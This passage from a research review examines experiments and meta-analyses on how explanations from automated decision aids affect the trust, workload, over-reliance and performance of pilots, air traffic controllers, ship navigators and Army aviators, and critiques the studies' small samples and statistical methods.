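| Planner lacked something important | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The pilots took their extra knowledge into account, since they agreed with the planner much less when it lacked that knowledge. The rise from 0.16 to 0.42 may be a sign of over-reliance, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. In the same scenarios, the pilots' rankings also moved further from the typical ranking among the 12 pilots. But neither change was statistically reliable, and the researchers note that pilots may have disagreed about how much weight to give the extra information.

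The displays had no reliable effect on workload or on pilots' confidence in their ratings, in their choice of the best and worst options, or in the options the planner offered. Confidence was high throughout, which left little room for an increase. Some pilots judged a diversion by whether they could fly it themselves, despite instructions to use the planner's scale. An explanation of an airport's risks may have little influence on pilots who are thinking mainly about their own skill.

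### Diverting several aircraft under time pressure

A later NASA experiment, reported in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016), recorded what pilots did with the same kind of advice. Twelve commercial pilots played a future ground operator who helps aircraft with reduced crews. In each of six scenarios, they had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. The best option had at least an 80% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt for three of the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the other three.

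The three displays were similar to those in the earlier study, but this time even the simplest one gave a recommendation, which makes this experiment a better test of explanations. The second display added the chance of landing, and the third also added reasons. The computer recorded whether pilots checked the weather reports or approach charts behind the advice, and whether they looked into other airports. Adding reasons to the chance of landing made little difference to either behavior, so the table combines the second and third displays.

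| | Recommendation only | With landing chance, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the underlying data, low-risk aircraft | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the underlying data, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked into other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked into other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

When the screen showed the chance of a successful landing, pilots checked the data less often, and for low-risk aircraft they also explored about half as many of the recommendations. Time was short, so spending less of it on the safer aircraft was sensible. Pilots who saw only the recommendation treated low-risk and high-risk aircraft alike, apparently without noticing which were in more danger. Trust rose across the three displays.

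For high-risk aircraft, the pilots seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the danger but not that it had found the best option. Sadler and colleagues do not explain why, but the pilots' comments suggest one possible reason. They named the services available for their airline at the diversion airport as one of the most important factors in an emergency, and the planner's risk estimate did not include these. When every option is dangerous, pilots may also want to check for themselves that there is nothing better.

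The paper's abstract reports that agreement rose with transparency, but the statistical test showed no reliable effect. Agreement ranged from 73% to 95% and was reliably lower only for high-risk aircraft. With rates so high and only 12 pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

The results do not show whether it was safe for pilots to check less. The recommended airport was always the best one the algorithm could find, so pilots who skipped the checks lost nothing. If a recommendation had been based on an outdated weather report, the landing chance would have been wrong too, and fewer pilots would have opened the report that would have revealed the error. The students in the vehicle task faced a similar risk when an aid displayed high confidence.

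The experiment did not measure workload. Fewer checks suggest less work per aircraft, but pilots complained about having to open so many menus and wanted the weather and charts to appear automatically beside the recommendation. That change would make checking easier, and pilots might then check more than they would if given an extra sentence of reasoning.

### Ship's navigators supervising a collision-avoidance system

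In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues developed similar displays for ships that may one day sail without a crew. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, researchers in the doctoral project behind this work observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. Five navigators then helped develop the display in workshops.

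*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting experiment, in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. It also used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

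Navigators understood the situation better when the display was more transparent, and their mental workload did not increase. Complex traffic normally made the situation harder to understand, but with transparency it no longer reduced navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when it showed its reasoning, a delay that was not reflected in their workload ratings. The researchers advise caution in time-critical uses, where a navigator might understand the plan too late to change it.

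The results show how well and how quickly the navigators interpreted the system, but not how often they would accept a bad manoeuvre. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a study closer to the decision whether to accept a manoeuvre. Navigators in a full-mission simulator saw a suggested route on their electronic chart, either to avoid another ship or to hold course under the collision regulations. Afterwards they discussed how trustworthy and understandable the system was and suggested improvements. These discussions help designers decide what to display, but navigators may not be able to predict how they would react to a wrong route at sea.

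### Army aviators with four tasks at once

The main report of explanations making professionals' work harder comes from the US Army. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. An automated aid could take over any of the tasks.

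In half the sessions, the aid suggested handing over a task and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the other half, it took over the task automatically. The display was either "opaque", with only a switch for each task, or "transparent". The transparent version added a panel that showed the aid's estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which it would act, and it let the aviator adjust some of its settings. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations.

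Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, and they recommend opaque displays as the default for demanding flights. Their main statistical test combined ten measures, including ratings, heart rhythm, pupil size and task scores, and found a reliable difference between the displays (p = 0.002). But the individual measures do not support that conclusion:

| Measure, averaged over both kinds of handover | Opaque | Transparent | Reliable difference? |
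|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Pupil widening since rest | 9.3% | 5.6% | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |

The aviators did not rate the work as harder with the transparent display. Only two of the ten measures differed reliably, and the published averages for both are better with the transparent display, although the report's text states the opposite.

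The contradiction may come from the scoring. The researchers reversed the sign of every performance score so that a higher number always meant more workload, and they may later have read the reversed scores as the originals. Or the table may be wrong and the text right. The text and table also conflict on how well aviators could predict what would happen next. According to the text, they predicted better with the opaque display, but the average scores in the table are 0.29 for the opaque display and 0.63 for the transparent one. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency increases workload.

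An increase in workload would still be plausible in a task like this. In the students' vehicle task, where workload fell slightly, the extra information did calculations that participants would otherwise have had to do, and they had nothing else to attend to. The heatmap similarly showed controllers which turns were safe. The Army panel explained why the aid proposed taking over a task, but it did not help aviators answer the radio or balance the fuel, and it competed with four other tasks for their visual attention.

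The professional studies that measured workload gave these results:

| Experiment | Information added | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Westin and colleagues | Diagram, then text with the intended gap | No reliable change in ratings |
| Cartocci and colleagues | Heatmap of alternatives | Lower EEG index |
| Ho and colleagues | Landing chance, then reasons | No reliable change in ratings |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Reasoning and input data | No increase |
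| Vogl and colleagues | Panel on the aid's estimates and thresholds | No reliable change in ratings, but a disputed increase in a combined score |

These results are compatible with the small fall in workload among students, which was at most 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment in which everyone uses both displays would need about 200 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. The results suggest that a well-designed explanation seldom makes professionals feel much busier, at least in a simulator.

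Asking aviators before taking over a task had a clearer benefit than explaining. On questions about the current situation, such as which tasks the aid had recently controlled, aviators averaged 0.84 when they could accept or decline a handover and 0.64 when the aid took over without asking. People probably remember a handover better if they had to decide on it. Aviators also spent less of their time watching the fuel task after handing it over voluntarily, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust, although their trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference.

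### What small samples and simulators leave open

A study in which 12 pilots each use every display can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, compared with about 0.5 for a study with 34 navigators. The pilot study found no reliable effect on confidence or workload, but it could have missed changes that would matter in a cockpit.

Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. All 12 pilots in the emergency-landing study had taken part in NASA research before, so they may have been unusually interested in new technology. The Toulouse experts were mostly instructors, who are used to explaining decisions and may expect the same from others. Controllers in daily operations might have less patience with explanations.

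The simulations also left out much of the job. The MAHALO controllers had no radio conversations, and each short run contained a single conflict. They had solved each of the two conflicts six times by hand before receiving advice on it nine times. Rotating the map could have disguised some of the repetition, but controllers with this much practice may have needed little explanation. The NASA pilots who used slides had unlimited time and could not contact air traffic control or their airline, which they would do in a real diversion.

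The most serious gap is the lack of evidence on how professionals respond to bad advice. Only the emergency-landing study deliberately included scenarios in which the aid lacked important information, and each pilot saw just three of them. The other experiments can show whether professionals like, understand or accept advice, but they provide almost no evidence on whether explanations help them reject advice that would endanger an aircraft or ship. Experience might help professionals spot such errors without an explanation, but it might equally make them quick to accept a solution that looks familiar.

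None of these experiments took place in live operations. Cartocci and colleagues call for research in live operations or in "shadow mode", in which an aid produces advice for real traffic but nobody acts on it. Shadow trials would let researchers collect an aid's real mistakes and later show them to controllers with and without explanations. Researchers could also use records of live use from the Maastricht centre, which has a display related to the solution space diagram, to find out whether controllers still consult the display after months of routine work.

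## Reviews and meta-analyses

An experiment with 12 pilots or 21 controllers cannot show whether an explanation raises workload slightly, but many such experiments together might. Some reviewers describe the results and count how many experiments found an effect. Others carry out a meta-analysis, which converts the results to a common scale and averages them. So far the counts look more encouraging than the meta-analytic averages.

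### Counting the results

The most systematic review is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments, published from January 2000 to 5 January 2021, that compared levels of transparency in safety-critical work. The search found 1,714 records. They cut these to 59 by removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts, then kept 17 after reading the full papers. Nine of the 17 studies were military.

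| What participants did | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to an aid's proposals | 6 | No change in any study | Better decisions in three, no effect in one |
| Supervised an automated system and stepped in when necessary | 5 | Lower in three, higher in one | Mostly better |
| Only monitored a system | 6 | Lower in one, higher in one | Rarely measured |

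In total, two studies found higher workload and four found lower workload. The others that reported it found no change.

Neither increase is strong evidence of greater mental effort. In one study, people looked longer at the display, but it also had more on it to look at. In the other, the NASA-TLX score rose mainly because of the physical demand subscale, and the researchers thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical work. The evidence for the decreases is not much stronger. Two came from similar experiments on supervising drones. A third came from a study in which an automated wingman told people that it would support them and correct their errors, which is closer to an offer of help than an explanation.

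Only two of the 17 studies tested professional operators, one using nuclear control room staff and the other airline pilots. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

Counting studies by outcome can also hide mixed results within a single experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency made decisions about proposals less accurate. But one of the studies they list as showing an improvement seems to be the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite for the opposite result. An experiment with several levels of transparency can support both descriptions, depending on which levels the reviewer compares.

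Bhaskara's 2017 review for the Australian defence department covers five studies and does not describe a systematic search. Three studies measured workload, all with the NASA-TLX, and none found a difference. Bhaskara still warns that too much information may overwhelm operators, because in some studies people performed worse at the highest level of transparency than at the level below. If this warning is right, a display can harm decisions without raising workload ratings.

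The review provides little evidence on over-reliance because only one of its five studies separately reported how often people rejected wrong recommendations. In that study, by Mercado and colleagues, the rate rose from 67% to 81% when the display showed uncertainty as well as the aid's reasoning, though each person saw very few wrong recommendations.

Bhaskara and two colleagues published another review in 2020, also of five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, they noted a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study. With so few studies, a single measurement can change a review's conclusion.

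### How a count can miss a real effect

Suppose six laboratories test the same explanation. Each compares 30 people who see it with 30 who don't, and workload scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. The results are:

| Laboratory | Rise in workload | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | −8 to 12 |
| B | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| C | 5 points | −5 to 15 |
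| D | 8 points | −2 to 18 |
| E | 4 points | −6 to 14 |
| F | 8 points | −2 to 18 |
| All six, pooled | 6 points | 2 to 10 |

The pooled estimate shows a clear increase, although every laboratory's interval includes zero. All six results point the same way, and the average of 360 people is more precise than the average of 60. A reviewer who counted significant results would report that none of the six studies found an increase.

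These results would not be unusual if the true rise were 6 points. A study of this size has only about a 21% chance of detecting that rise, so there is roughly a one in four chance that all six will miss it. More studies of the same size would not help a reviewer who counts significant results. Of 100 such studies, about 79 would find nothing significant, and the case for "no effect" would look overwhelming.

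"No significant rise in workload" therefore means that the study did not detect a rise. To show that any rise is too small to matter, researchers must first decide how large a rise would matter, then show that the interval lies below that limit. If the limit is 5 points, none of the six laboratories, including laboratory A, could rule out a harmful rise. With the same spread of scores, a study would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling one out when the explanation has no effect. If each person used both displays and their two scores correlated at 0.5, it would need about 125 people in total. Few of the experiments with professionals had close to that many participants.

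### The meta-analyses

The largest synthesis, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), covers 81 studies. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes its statistical claims about performance, workload, trust and situation awareness as "partial". Other researchers cite the synthesis, together with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or raising perceived workload.

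Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis, part of a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, included only randomised experiments, 46 in all. It separated those that disclosed one additional type of information about the automation from those that disclosed two or more. Rajabiyazdi calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between conditions in standard deviations, for each study and then took a weighted average across studies.

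Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes an analysis of ten studies that found no conclusive evidence that transparency improves task performance on average. This result does not rule out an average benefit.

Rajabiyazdi also concludes that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". An average effect cannot settle whether this is true, because it does not show how much the effect varies from one system to another. The analysis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies. This type of model can also give a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of the next similar system will probably fall.

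For example, suppose ten studies give an average gain from transparency of 0.3 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. The average benefit is then fairly clear. But if the true effects vary between systems with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new system runs from about −0.45 to 1.05. A designer would therefore still have good reason to test whether a new display does harm.

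Strict matching reduces the number of studies that can be compared. Thirty of the 46 experiments measured task performance, but incomplete reporting and differences between studies kept many results out of any one comparison. When Rajabiyazdi divided the ten studies by the skill the task required, eight fell into one group and the other two groups had one each, so the analysis could not show whether the effect depends on skill.

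### Why the syntheses disagree

The reviews define transparency differently. Van de Merwe and colleagues included any display that let people see into the automation, so their 17 studies include coloured icons, spoken fault reports and a drone that could discuss its abilities in ordinary language. Only part of that evidence is relevant to readers who take transparency to mean giving reasons for a recommendation.

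Reviews also combine studies of different tasks. An explanation may help someone choose between two plans but distract someone who is watching a plant start up. In the nuclear study, operators did better when the information appeared next to the components it described, but they missed more process deviations when separate displays described an agent running the whole plant. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, an October 2026 article on over-reliance, argues that explanations can work well in simple tasks with accurate advice, but may increase acceptance of wrong advice when the situation is uncertain. An average across both kinds of task could be close to zero even if explanations helped in one and did harm in the other.

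Results also depend on the aid's reliability. Suppose each decision has two options and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. The share of correct decisions rises by 8 points if the aid is right 90% of the time, by 5 points if it is right 75% of the time, and not at all if it is right half the time. The explanation changes acceptance by the same amount in each case, but a meta-analysis of "performance" would show three different effects.

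Pooling results works better when the experiments share a task, as in the six uninhabited-vehicle experiments that Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues combined. However, their result applies to only one family of displays.

### Unpublished and unreported results

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In the example of the six laboratories, the true rise in workload was 6 points. If journals published only significant increases, the average published rise would be about 13 points, and pooling the published studies would give a precise estimate that was too high.

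The direction of publication bias probably depends on the outcome. Researchers usually hope to find that explanations improve performance, so unpublished null results would make explanations look better than they are. For workload, designers often want to find no increase, and that result is easy to publish alongside a gain in accuracy. The workload results most likely to go unpublished may be those in which a new display made the work harder.

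Some results may be missing from the evidence. One of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review measured workload with two questionnaires but reported neither result. The review also left out technical reports, where laboratories often put unremarkable findings. Rajabiyazdi lists selective reporting as a limitation of the evidence and had not yet assessed publication bias or study quality when presenting the results.

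### Newer reviews of format, trust and reliance

In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments published between January 2023 and June 2025. They screened 1,565 articles and kept 33, of which 20 dealt with explanations. These explanations included text, heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that influenced the system, and combinations of formats.

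Some studies found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps helped with difficult visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, or that they increased cognitive load, especially when people received several types at once. The review cites the same two papers for the benefits of heatmaps and for these drawbacks, so the evidence on format and load is limited. That evidence suggests that a display can help people understand a system and still require more effort from them.

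The review's comparison of text with speech is even weaker. Two healthcare studies found that people preferred text to spoken or embodied interfaces, such as an on-screen character. The studies averaged only 18 participants, and they shared four authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

Most of the studies (24 of 33) also relied entirely on participants' own ratings of trust, and only seven recorded behaviour. The search favoured studies that used ratings because it required phrases such as "trust scale" or "trust in explainability". It could easily have missed an experiment that counted accepted and rejected recommendations without mentioning trust in these terms.

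In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, covered 57 studies and identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence or their performance improved. Three of those 11 also reported over-reliance or bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. The reviewers grouped studies by the outcomes they reported, and many of the other 46 may not have tested reliance at all, so these counts are not success and failure rates. Neither of these 2026 reviews gives a pooled estimate of how explanations affect reliance.

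Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies of automation that takes over or hands back tasks as conditions change. This automation lowered workload by about 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.25 to 0.75). Explanations, which leave the decision with the person, lowered it by at most 0.2 in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 vehicle experiment.

### Which outcomes the reviews cover

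Trust and task performance have the most evidence. Of the 46 experiments that Rajabiyazdi found, 38 measured trust, 30 measured performance and 12 measured situation awareness. The number that measured workload is 24 on one slide and 20 on another. Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the results for trust, workload or situation awareness.

Many studies have measured how explanations affect workload, but the size of the effect is poorly estimated. Experiments published since van de Merwe and colleagues' search ended in 2021 are mostly consistent with their count of workload findings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* found no change in workload among its 34 navigators, and *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* found a decrease.

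The reviews cover agreement much less. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded studies that measured only acceptance, trust or usability, and few of the studies they kept separated right recommendations from wrong ones. These reviews can show whether people performed better with an explanation, but seldom whether they became better at rejecting bad advice.

None of the transparency reviews or meta-analyses treats users' self-confidence or decision confidence as a separate outcome. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention a rating of people's confidence in their own situation awareness, but they count it as a measure of situation awareness. Abramson and colleagues place three studies in a category called "confidence", but it concerns how certain the system sounds.

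Format is nearly as neglected, because the transparency reviews compare displays by how much information they show. If one laboratory adds a chart and another adds a paragraph, both count as higher transparency, and the averaged results hide any difference between the effects of text and graphics.
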